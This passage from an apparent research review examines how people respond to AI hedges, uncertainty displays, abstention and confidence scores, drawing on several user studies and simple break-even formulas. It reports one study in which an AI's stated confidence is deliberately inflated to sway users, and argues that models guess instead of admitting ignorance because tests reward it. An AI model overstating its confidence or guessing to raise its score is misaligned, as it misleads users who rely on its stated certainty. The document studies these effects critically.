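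*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to an AI's uncertainty in two experiments with 80 Americans each. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from a few facts, such as living space and number of bedrooms. They then saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimates. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's central figure. Half of the participants learned that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had to pass a test on what this meant.

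People gave the advice less weight as the range got wider, whichever explanation they had. Among those whose first estimate was outside the range, the decline was about 50% steeper when the doubt came from missing knowledge, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Relying less on wider ranges was sensible here, because the researchers had placed the midpoints of those ranges further from the true price.

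People could also test their own estimates against the range. A guess of $200,000 is well outside a range of $270,000 to $330,000, but inside one of $120,000 to $480,000. People moved much less towards the midpoint when their first estimate was already inside the range. A wide range can therefore make people feel that the AI has confirmed their guess, when it has only failed to rule it out.

In the second experiment, all participants saw a price range for each of 16 apartments. One group also saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, for the doubt due to chance and the doubt due to missing knowledge. The ratings did not significantly change the average weight on advice, which was 0.45 with them and 0.48 without. But people who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright more often when either kind of doubt was high, though for missing knowledge the difference fell just short of statistical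 significance. When both ratings were very high, at least half of the final estimates did not move towards the AI's figure. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether any of this made the estimates more accurate.

People who saw both ratings reacted about equally to the two kinds of doubt, but a larger experiment found a difference. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds of doubt reduced reliance compared with advice with no information about uncertainty, but doubt due to chance reduced it more. This is the opposite of what the calculation above implies people should do, unless participants thought they knew something about the patients that the AI didn't.

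It is also surprising because Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of advisers who doubt themselves but not of those who describe an uncertain outcome. Perhaps people who learn that costs are largely random see little point in taking anyone's advice. *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), an earlier report by Asrzad and colleagues of what appears to be the same experiment, also found that people trusted advice more when it came with low stated uncertainty than when it came with no information about uncertainty, which again suggests that people don't treat all statements of uncertainty as warnings.

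The evidence does not support a general rule that people react worse to one kind of doubt than to the other. Naming the source of the doubt may still help people decide whether to seek a specialist's opinion.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a long answer

Most of the hedges described so far apply to a single answer or estimate, but a chatbot's response can contain many claims. If five of the 50 claims in a scientist's biography are wrong, "I'm not sure" at the top doesn't help the reader find them. Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading individual words to mark the doubtful places made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate.

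In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to give readers more help with each mark. They first watched 12 people read long AI answers and asked them what they would do about the parts they doubted. The participants usually wanted to search the web to check a doubtful date or name, but to ask the model again when a passage was vague. Some doubts didn't seem worth the effort of resolving.

The resulting system, U-Lens, marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that don't seem to fit together. For most of these, it uses signals such as the probabilities the model gave to its words to estimate the chance that the text is unsupported. The researchers trained this estimate on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers. U-Lens lists the marked parts in order of priority. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching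 for a source, asking another model or leaving the question open.

Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Both used the same method to estimate support. The 18 participants, all regular users of language models, checked one long answer with each display. They had to imagine that they were preparing the text for a teammate and could check only five items.

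| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on items with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Right judgements about the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in correct judgements. Nearly every check with U-Lens was of an item that contained an error, compared with about two thirds of checks with the sentence labels. But people still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked.

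The study is small, and the analysis seems to leave out two participants, since 18 people can't average exactly 1.75 checks. U-Lens also differed from the simpler display in its ranking, smaller marks, explanations and suggested steps, and the benefit could have come from any of these. The suggested steps were probably not the main cause, because people took the recommended step in only 43 of 90 checks.

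Several participants worried about errors in text that U-Lens had left unmarked. One said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors people missed this way. As with plain answers, readers may assume that unmarked text is safe. This risk could be greater in a long answer, where the marks give the impression that the system has checked everything else.

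## Whether feedback and expertise teach people to use hedges

Many participants in the experiments described so far used an unfamiliar AI for a short time and never learned which of its answers were right. They may have responded badly to hedges only because they had no chance to learn how well the hedges predicted mistakes. If so, people who use the same AI for months should do better, and so should experts who can judge its answers themselves. But if the problem is a lasting habit, experience won't change their responses much.

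### Confident advisers with a visible record

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether advisers still gain from sounding confident once people know how accurate the advisers are. In the first study, accurate advisers gained credibility by showing confidence, but people gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In the second, where information about accuracy was unavailable or cost something to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

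People were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance data when the adviser was more confident. They were therefore least inclined to check the records of confident advisers who are often wrong, which most need checking. Similarly, if chatbot users check hedged answers more often than decisive ones, they will find a larger share of a hedging chatbot's mistakes and could wrongly conclude that it makes more of them.

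### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people learn about a chatbot's record. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible.

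In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students then switched to the model's answer. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
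|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The model's record affected its influence only when students got feedback. Without it, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, students who had seen the model make four mistakes followed it more often than the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would have expected by chance. Switching was easy because the fifth conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of.

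The third experiment removed this advantage and randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last conversation was now about a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who got feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the model had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% switched if the model had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, and the difference was not significant.

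The 67% shows a limit of feedback, because students who knew the model had a perfect record were the most likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. A record shows how far to trust a source in general, but people need another signal, such as an accurate hedge, to know when a usually reliable source is likely to be wrong.

Some groups in the same experiment saw only a line stating the model's answer. With feedback, 25% switched after four right answers and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So students could learn from the model's record without any discussion, but they needed feedback on the correct answers to do so.

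The students in the conversations had also read a warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Every student saw it, so we can't tell how much it helped, but most students in the second experiment still followed a model that was always wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. If people start out trusting an AI this much, those who get no feedback may have little reason to become more careful.

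### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

People have some ways to judge advisers without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that they use their own confident answers as a substitute for the truth. For example, someone who is certain that the left box holds more dots will think less of an adviser who says "right", but has less reason to do so if they were only guessing.

A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. Then

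rate of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree on 66% of questions with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time, a gap of 12 points. On the questions where the person is confident, and right 90% of the time, the rates are 82% and 58%. This gap is twice as large, so agreement with the person's confident answers is a much better test of the adviser.

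In the dots task, people learned which advisers were accurate without being told the right answers. They also valued advisers who were right more often when they said "I'm sure" than when they said "I think". This is the best evidence that people can learn without feedback whether an adviser's hedges are informative. But the experiment had only 23 people in each group, and they made the same kind of simple judgement many times. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule, then a rash, then a recipe has much less evidence for judging its hedges.

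The method fails when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. Suppose a person and two advisers are each right 70% of the time. One adviser makes exactly the same mistakes as the person, so always agrees with them. The other makes independent mistakes, so agrees with them 58% of the time. The person will prefer the first adviser, even though that adviser can never correct them. Pescetelli and Yeung found the distortions they had predicted when advisers' judgements were correlated with participants' own. This could easily happen with AI, since Berger and colleagues found that people and AI systems tended to get the same cases wrong.

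In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model's agreement with students' own answers didn't help them judge how accurate it was. The first four conversations were about answers the students were very confident in, but half of those answers were wrong. However accurate the model was, it agreed with two of the four answers and disagreed with the other two. Students who judged it by agreement would therefore have given the same score to a model that was always right and one that was always wrong. Ordinary users could judge a model better this way if their confident answers are usually correct.

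Students could still judge the quality of the model's arguments to some extent. In the first four conversations of the experiment without feedback, they sided with the model that was always right in 83% of disagreements, and with the model that was always wrong in 53%. Afterwards, they estimated that the model that was always wrong had made more mistakes. But both models were equally persuasive in the fifth conversation, so students seem to have rejected some bad arguments without concluding that they should be warier of the source.

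### After a confident mistake

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023), an early study of what happens after people discover a mistake, used a betting game in which an AI's stated confidence was sometimes misleading. Even a few misleading cases reduced people's trust and performance, and both recovered very slowly. Confident wrong answers and unconfident right answers were both harmful, but in different ways.

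This fits with broader research on errors. According to the literature review in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, trust in an automated system tends to fall quickly after errors and is often hard to restore fully, even once the system performs steadily again. LeClerc's road managers may have been an example, since they got no benefit from probabilities if they had seen the less accurate forecasts first.

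The later results from Jones and colleagues suggest that a confident mistake hurts an AI's reputation only if users find out about it. The model that was always wrong won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth when users got feedback, but its success rate did not change systematically when they got none. A developer who relied on users' reactions to discourage confident mistakes would therefore get the weakest signal on the questions users find hardest to check.

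Feedback can also make people too wary. This may have happened in the experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, where people learned to recognise misleading confidence scores but did not make significantly better decisions. People may need more practice to learn to correct for misleading confidence than to recognise it.

### Gig drivers who used earnings estimates

Workers who use an AI to plan their hours have a stronger reason to learn from it than students in an experiment do. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it repeatedly and could compare its estimates with their actual pay.

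The researchers compared four displays:

- average earnings for the week
- average earnings for each day
- average weekly earnings with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure
- the same range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average instead of what "you will earn"

All four also showed estimates for each hour, which included ranges in the last two displays.

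Ranges increased drivers' trust in the tool, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to the tool's errors. Trust and willingness to rely on the tool also depended on how accurate drivers thought its estimates were. More detailed estimates and the cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it.

A range can change which outcomes people see as errors. If a driver's earnings vary evenly around the average, they will fall below a single estimate of the average in about half of all weeks, and the tool may soon seem too optimistic. The range's pessimistic figure was the 10th percentile of past earnings, so the driver should earn less than that in only about one week in ten. LeClerc gave a similar explanation for why people trusted temperature forecasts more when they came with probabilities.

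The study is useful because the drivers had a real interest in the estimates, but it does not show whether they learned to use the ranges well. A driver could trust the tool more and still choose poor hours. With about 13 people for each display, the differences between displays are uncertain. The cautious wording described how earnings vary among drivers, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that says "I'm not sure".

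### Clinicians and displayed certainty

Experts can judge some advice without waiting for the outcome. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI. Of those that compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts, nine found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts.

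Experts tended to trust AI less, and in five of ten studies they followed it less often. Jackson and colleagues argue that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice, and that whether this helps depends on how good they are compared with the AI. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, even though it was usually more accurate.

Only two of the 45 studies examined the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. (The experiment by Jaki and colleagues, in which this information helped, is not one of them.) According to Jackson and colleagues, the first study found that this information improved diagnosis overall but worsened it when the AI was highly certain.

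In *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff looked at 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and said whether each showed a particular kind of heart attack. For most of the ECGs, the researchers made up a figure and presented it as the computer's certainty that the ECG showed this kind of heart attack.

In the data from Knoery and colleagues, clinicians were right less often in readings with a certainty figure (1,868 of 2,535, or 73.7%) than in readings without one (574 of 727, or 79.0%). Yet the researchers report that the figures increased the odds of a correct reading, with an odds ratio of 1.063. Dividing the share of wrong readings that had a figure (81.3%) by the share of right readings that had one (76.5%) gives 1.063, so they seem to have interpreted the ratio backwards.

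The paper's results for each level of certainty confirm this. The percentages in the table are the paper's odds ratios converted into rates, and they add up to the 1,868 correct readings.

| Computer's stated certainty of a heart attack | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 727 | 79.0% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81.2% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 74.8% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 64.9% |

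Only the drop for high certainty was statistically significant. Knoery and colleagues suggest that clinicians deferred to the computer when it seemed certain and looked more carefully when it did not. A simpler explanation is that clinicians believed the figures, which were often misleading. Only 12 of the 36 ECGs showed the heart attack in question, and the researchers classified the figures as misleading in 1,086 readings and correct in 906, so clinicians who believed a high figure would often have been wrong. A low figure expressed doubt, but it was also evidence that the patient was not having this kind of heart attack, which was true of most of the ECGs.

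The ECGs without figures were also different from those with them and may have been easier to read, which further weakens the comparison. Still, the study does not support the idea that showing clinicians certainty figures helps them regardless of the figures' quality. Knoery and colleagues also report that cardiology doctors were the only group whose accuracy improved significantly with the figures. If that ratio is also reversed, they were the only group whose accuracy became significantly worse.

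According to Jackson and colleagues, explanations of the AI's advice in the second study helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. All the physicians saw how certain the AI was, and the study compared two kinds of explanation. It therefore suggests what to show experts alongside uncertain advice, but not whether knowing the advice is uncertain helps them.

### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

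None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from seeing what happened to their patients. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physicians found out whether the patient recovered.

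Whatever their label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both types was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates in percentage points. The expected recovery rates in the table are calculated from how often physicians gave the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
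|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Expected recoveries, treated and untreated together | 65% | 48% |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 |

The physicians had immediate feedback on all 60 patients but still rated the drug as more effective for those the AI had labelled highly sensitive. They gave the drug to more of these patients, so more of them recovered, which may be one reason the label looked right. To see that the label was wrong, a physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups, or only the untreated ones. But the physicians left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they saw little of how such patients did without the drug.

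In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone. The physicians again generally trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug did not work.

The physicians could not use their medical knowledge in the task, because the disease was invented and they knew nothing about a patient except the label. In a real clinic they might notice that a label conflicted with a patient's history. The labels also described the patients, not the AI's confidence in its advice. But a hedge can distort feedback in a similar way. A doctor who never follows hedged recommendations may never find out how many would have worked, and could go on ignoring them even if most were right.

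### Where users get useful feedback

The evidence suggests inexperience is part of the problem, because people adjust how much they trust an adviser when they quickly learn which answers were right. Learning what a hedge means is harder, because people need to compare the outcomes of hedged and unhedged advice.

Learning to use hedges can take a long time, even with perfect feedback. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones were wrong. Someone who was told whether each answer was right would need to see about 115 answers before this difference was twice as large as its typical variation by chance, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from luck. They would need about 430 if the model was wrong only 10% of the time overall but still hedged on the same shares of its right and wrong answers. More informative hedges would be much quicker to learn.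 If an AI hedged on 30% of its answers and was wrong on 45% of those but only 10% of the rest, about 30 answers would be enough.

A programmer who runs AI-suggested code may see within seconds whether it works, and could try hundreds of suggestions in a few weeks. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator could see whether the aircraft responded to a recovery attempt. Gig drivers can compare estimates with their pay every week, though demand and luck also affect what they earn.

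Doctors often get much poorer feedback. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or go to another hospital when the treatment fails, and doctors usually don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In finance, a decision's outcome may take years to appear and depends heavily on chance. By the same rule of thumb, an investor would need the results of about 400 predictions to tell an adviser who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing. Jones and colleagues add that advice on diet and careers has similar problems, and that some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

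What users learn about a model's hedges can also go out of date. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment but had to switch to GPT-5 for their fourth because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Someone who had learned when to trust the old model's hedges could not assume that the new one hedged in the same way.

People who ask a chatbot a single question on an unfamiliar subject have no record to learn from. Someone who asks once whether two medicines are safe to take together can't learn from experience what "I'm not sure" means, so they have to judge the hedge by its wording or check the answer elsewhere.

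## What the evidence implies for how models should hedge

Most users will never learn how often a chatbot's hedged answers are wrong, so developers have to decide which answers to hedge. Experiments can help them decide by measuring how much hedges reduce people's reliance on wrong answers and on right ones.

### When a hedge does more good than harm

Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of an answer by a if the answer is wrong and by b if it is right. Accepting a wrong answer costs W, and rejecting a right one costs R. If q is the hedge precision, the average gain per hedged answer is

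gain = q × a × W − (1 − q) × b × R

So hedging helps when

q > bR ÷ (aW + bR)

In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, so a working system could produce hedges like these. They cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 16 percentage points and of right moves by about 37. If accepting a wrong move is as bad as rejecting a right one, the hedges break even when about 70% of them fall on wrong moves (37 ÷ (16 + 37)). The actual share was 69%, so they did roughly as much harm as good. If accepting a wrong move were five times as bad, the break-even share would fall to about 32%, and the same hedges would be well worth having.

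These estimates are very imprecise. The 16-point drop was not statistically significant, and the 37-point drop comes from only 13 right moves. Suppose both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the true drop for wrong moves were 25 points, as it was when hedges appeared only on mistakes, the break-even would be 60%. If it were 5 points, the break-even would be 88%.

The formula also ignores any effect that hedging some answers has on how people treat the rest. The average acceptance rates for all moves include that effect and give a similar result. People who saw these hedges accepted a right move or turned down a wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the same descriptions without hedges. If accepting a wrong move were five times as bad as turning down a right one, the hedges would have reduced the average harm per move by about 8%.

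The break-even precision was lower in Kim and colleagues' medical study than in the puzzle. Impersonal hedges cut agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points and with right ones by about 12, so if both kinds of error matter equally, hedging helps when more than 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. The hedges were assigned at random and half of the hedged answers were wrong, so they helped slightly. Hedges with the same 50% precision would have done harm in the puzzle. The difference is probably because the medical participants could search the web.

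Developers can therefore lower the break-even precision by making answers easy to check, for instance by putting a link to a source beside the hedge. The calculation should also include the time users spend checking. Suppose that, because users check, hedges don't reduce acceptance of right answers (b is zero) but cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points. If a mistake costs $100 and each hedge costs the user an average of $2 in time, hedging is worthwhile when precision is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%.

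The rule applies to single answers as well as averages, so a model should hedge an answer when that answer's chance of being wrong is above the break-even. Hedges with an average precision of 69% may include some on answers that are only 20% likely to be wrong, and a developer could improve the model's hedging by removing those.

### Why hedging gets harder as models improve

Hedge precision depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how well it places its hedges. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, t the share of wrong answers that the model hedges, and f the share of right answers that it hedges. Then

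hedge precision = e × t ÷ [e × t + (1 − e) × f]

Putting this into the break-even rule shows how much more often a model has to hedge on wrong answers than on right ones:

t ÷ f > (bR ÷ aW) × (1 − e) ÷ e

The table uses the drops of 16 and 37 points from the puzzle study.

| Share of answers that are wrong | t ÷ f needed at equal costs | t ÷ f needed if accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much |
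|---|---|---|
| 64%, as in the puzzle study | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 21 | 4.2 |
| 2% | 115 | 23 |

Where the required ratio is below 1, even random hedges would help. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 2.2 times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. If the models that Poelitz and colleagues tested had hedged whenever uncertainty was above its median, they would have hedged on 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones, a ratio of between 1.2 and 1.7. Signals this weak can help when a model is wrong half the time and its mistakes do a lot of harm, but they are far too weak when it is wrong on one answer in 50.

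People would probably react differently to an AI that was nearly always right, so the exact ratios won't apply to one. But the factor (1 − e) ÷ e grows quickly as errors become rare, and only a much better signal of the model's mistakes, or much greater harm from each one, can offset that growth. A model that becomes more accurate without getting better at spotting its own mistakes should hedge less often, and keep its hedges for questions where a mistake would be serious.

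### Giving no answer

A developer can also have the model abstain when it is in doubt. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of abstaining with hedging, because one of their groups had no AI. When the AI gave a right answer with an impersonal hedge, people were right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for people without the AI. When it gave a wrong answer with such a hedge, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 65%. Abstaining is better when the expected loss from a wrong hedged answer is larger than the expected gain from a right one:

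q × 0.167 > (1 − q) × 0.052

This holds when the answer has more than about a 24% chance of being wrong. The threshold would be higher for people who can't look the answer up, since they lose more when the AI doesn't answer. It also doesn't account for Xing's prediction that users will abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer.

When an AI abstains on some questions, this may affect how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds.

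One group got advice from the AI on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose at random which two decisions got no advice. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from each person's first choice. The table shows how often people switched to it.

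| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Their reaction to abstention differed significantly from everyone else's, but the drop among everyone else was not significant by itself. The reaction seems to have depended on how skilled people thought they were, since the quality of their first choices did not predict it.

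Abstaining sometimes seems to have kept experts willing to follow the AI's advice. When their own first choice was poor, experts who always got advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained followed its advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later. This comparison rests on only 182 answers, and the decline among experts who always got advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

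Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained rated the burden of dealing with its advice at 2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the other experts. Non-experts' ratings did not change. But they estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect is unexplained.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. Experts who became more receptive to a fallible AI would also accept more of its mistakes. But a real system would abstain mainly when its answers were doubtful, which should raise the quality of the answers it does give. The experiment had no group that saw hedged advice, so it can't show whether hedging or abstaining is better. It does suggest that abstention suits tools for confident professionals better than chatbots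 for people who want help with something they don't understand.

When it is unclear what the user meant, a model can ask. The models in the puzzle study seldom did. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often about instructions that had led to a wrong move in the original games (22.3%) as about those that had led to a right one (11.1%), though this difference nearly vanished when it got the puzzle as text instead of images. If the model had already understood correctly, the user only has to send one short reply, which is usually better for them than rejecting a right answer.

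### Offering a short list

A prediction set is a list of answers that probably includes the right one. Suppose a medical system scores ten possible diagnoses for each patient. Its developers take several hundred past cases and find the score that the correct diagnosis reached in 90% of them. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that scores at least that high. If new patients resemble the past ones, the list will include the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

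The length of a list of possible diagnoses shows how uncertain the system is. A doctor who sees only one diagnosis knows that the system found no serious alternative, while one who sees four knows which alternatives to rule out. "I'm not sure, but it's probably asthma" expresses uncertainty without naming the alternatives.

Whether a list of possible diagnoses helps depends on how well the user can choose from it. Suppose that on hard cases the system's first choice is right 65% of the time, and its list includes the right diagnosis 90% of the time. A doctor who picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time when it is listed will be right in 72% of all cases. A doctor who picks it less than about 72% of the time when it is listed would do better to take the system's first choice.

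The 90% is also an average over all patients. The lists could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common illnesses but only 50% of those with rare ones, so a patient with a rare illness might get a short, reassuring list that omits the right diagnosis. For a yes-or-no question, a list of both answers is the same as abstaining. Most questions to chatbots have no fixed set of possible answers to score.

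When a model answers a numerical question with a range, the range can seem to confirm a person's first guess, as in the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues. Similarly, a doctor who finds their first guess on a list of four diagnoses might take it as confirmed and not consider the other three.

### Whether stated confidence should match the odds

An AI that states its confidence as a number would most obviously give its actual chance of being right. But because people tend to give advice too little weight, some researchers have asked whether an AI should exaggerate its confidence to compensate.

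Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with two-choice questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm and people's incomes. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then adjust their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

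From 7,871 responses, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a person would move and how far. They then used it to find the best way of transforming the advice's confidence. If A is the log odds that the advice gives to its preferred answer, the confidence people saw was

shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence is unchanged. Increasing β raises the minimum confidence shown, so at β = 1 even 50% confidence appears as 73%. The best transformation had a large β, which made all the advice look fairly confident.

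New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample of 100 people, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings, 1.7 for cities, and 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

An AI that overstates its confidence can lead a person who underweights its advice to a more accurate conclusion. Suppose a person gives a 60% chance that a painting is Baroque, and an AI with independent evidence gives an 80% chance that it is Renaissance. Combining the two properly gives odds for Renaissance of (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or a 73% chance. If the person gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, which means using the square root of its odds, they arrive at 57%. If the AI displays 94% instead of 80%, the same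 person arrives at 73%.

But another user may already give the AI's evidence its full weight. If that person is 85% sure the painting is Baroque, the AI's honest figure of 80% for Renaissance raises their estimate for Renaissance from 15% to 41%, and they rightly keep their answer. The exaggerated figure raises it to 73%, and they switch to an answer that is probably wrong.

In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a calibrated one. Exaggeration helped in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, perhaps because the AI's advantage over people was larger. Li and Yang's AI was only slightly more accurate than people alone, so pushing people towards its advice could help little. In the Vodrahalli study, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. That study's simulations also predicted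 smaller gains from exaggeration when the advice was less accurate.

An obvious objection to misstating a model's confidence is that it is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users, and they do not propose it for practical use. A false 94% can also do harm beyond the user's choice of answer, because the user may repeat the figure to a colleague or use it to decide whether to pay for a second opinion.

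Users may also adapt. The participants had little chance to, since they answered 32 questions and never learned which advice was right. Over months, people who noticed that answers marked 94% were right only 80% of the time would start to discount the percentages. The developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect, until nearly every answer was marked close to 100% and users could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right.

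A newer proposal is to fit the AI's confidence to what the user already believes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that calibrated confidence can keep a sensible person from ever making the best decisions. In the invented example below, each cell gives the share of patients who are ill, and every cell has the same number of patients.

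| | AI gives a 40% chance of illness | AI gives a 60% chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 35% | 25% |
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 45% | 95% |

The AI is calibrated, since 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 60% of those to whom it gives 60%. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 30%. A doctor who thinks illness unlikely should then treat the patients to whom the AI gives 40% but not those to whom it gives 60%. A doctor who trusts higher figures more would not do this. Such a reversal can arise when the doctor has information that the AI lacks.

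Corvelo Benz and colleagues call a doctor's confidence and an AI's confidence perfectly aligned if the chance of illness never falls when either one rises. The doctor then needs only one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of their own. With five such levels and 100 possible AI figures, the doctor has to learn five cut-offs instead of the best action in up to 500 situations.

The paper proves that alignment makes learning easier. It measures how much more a person loses over T decisions than they would with the best possible decisions, when the person has H levels of confidence and the AI has B. Without alignment, this extra loss grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, a simple learning procedure keeps it to about √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses. In tests on data from two human studies, a procedure that assumed perfect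 alignment still did well when alignment was partial.

That learner is an algorithm that receives the right answer after every decision. Few people get such feedback, and people may not learn in the same way. The theory gives developers a good reason to build an AI's confidence scores with its users in mind, but it is not yet evidence that doing so helps people make better decisions over time.

Developers can account for how people behave without having the AI misstate the odds. Under the break-even rule, they use people's reactions to choose which answers to hedge, and any probability the AI states can remain accurate.

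### Why scoring and training reward guesses

A developer who has chosen a good rule for hedging still has to get a model to follow it, and the usual tests reward guessing instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess for the same reason students do on an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

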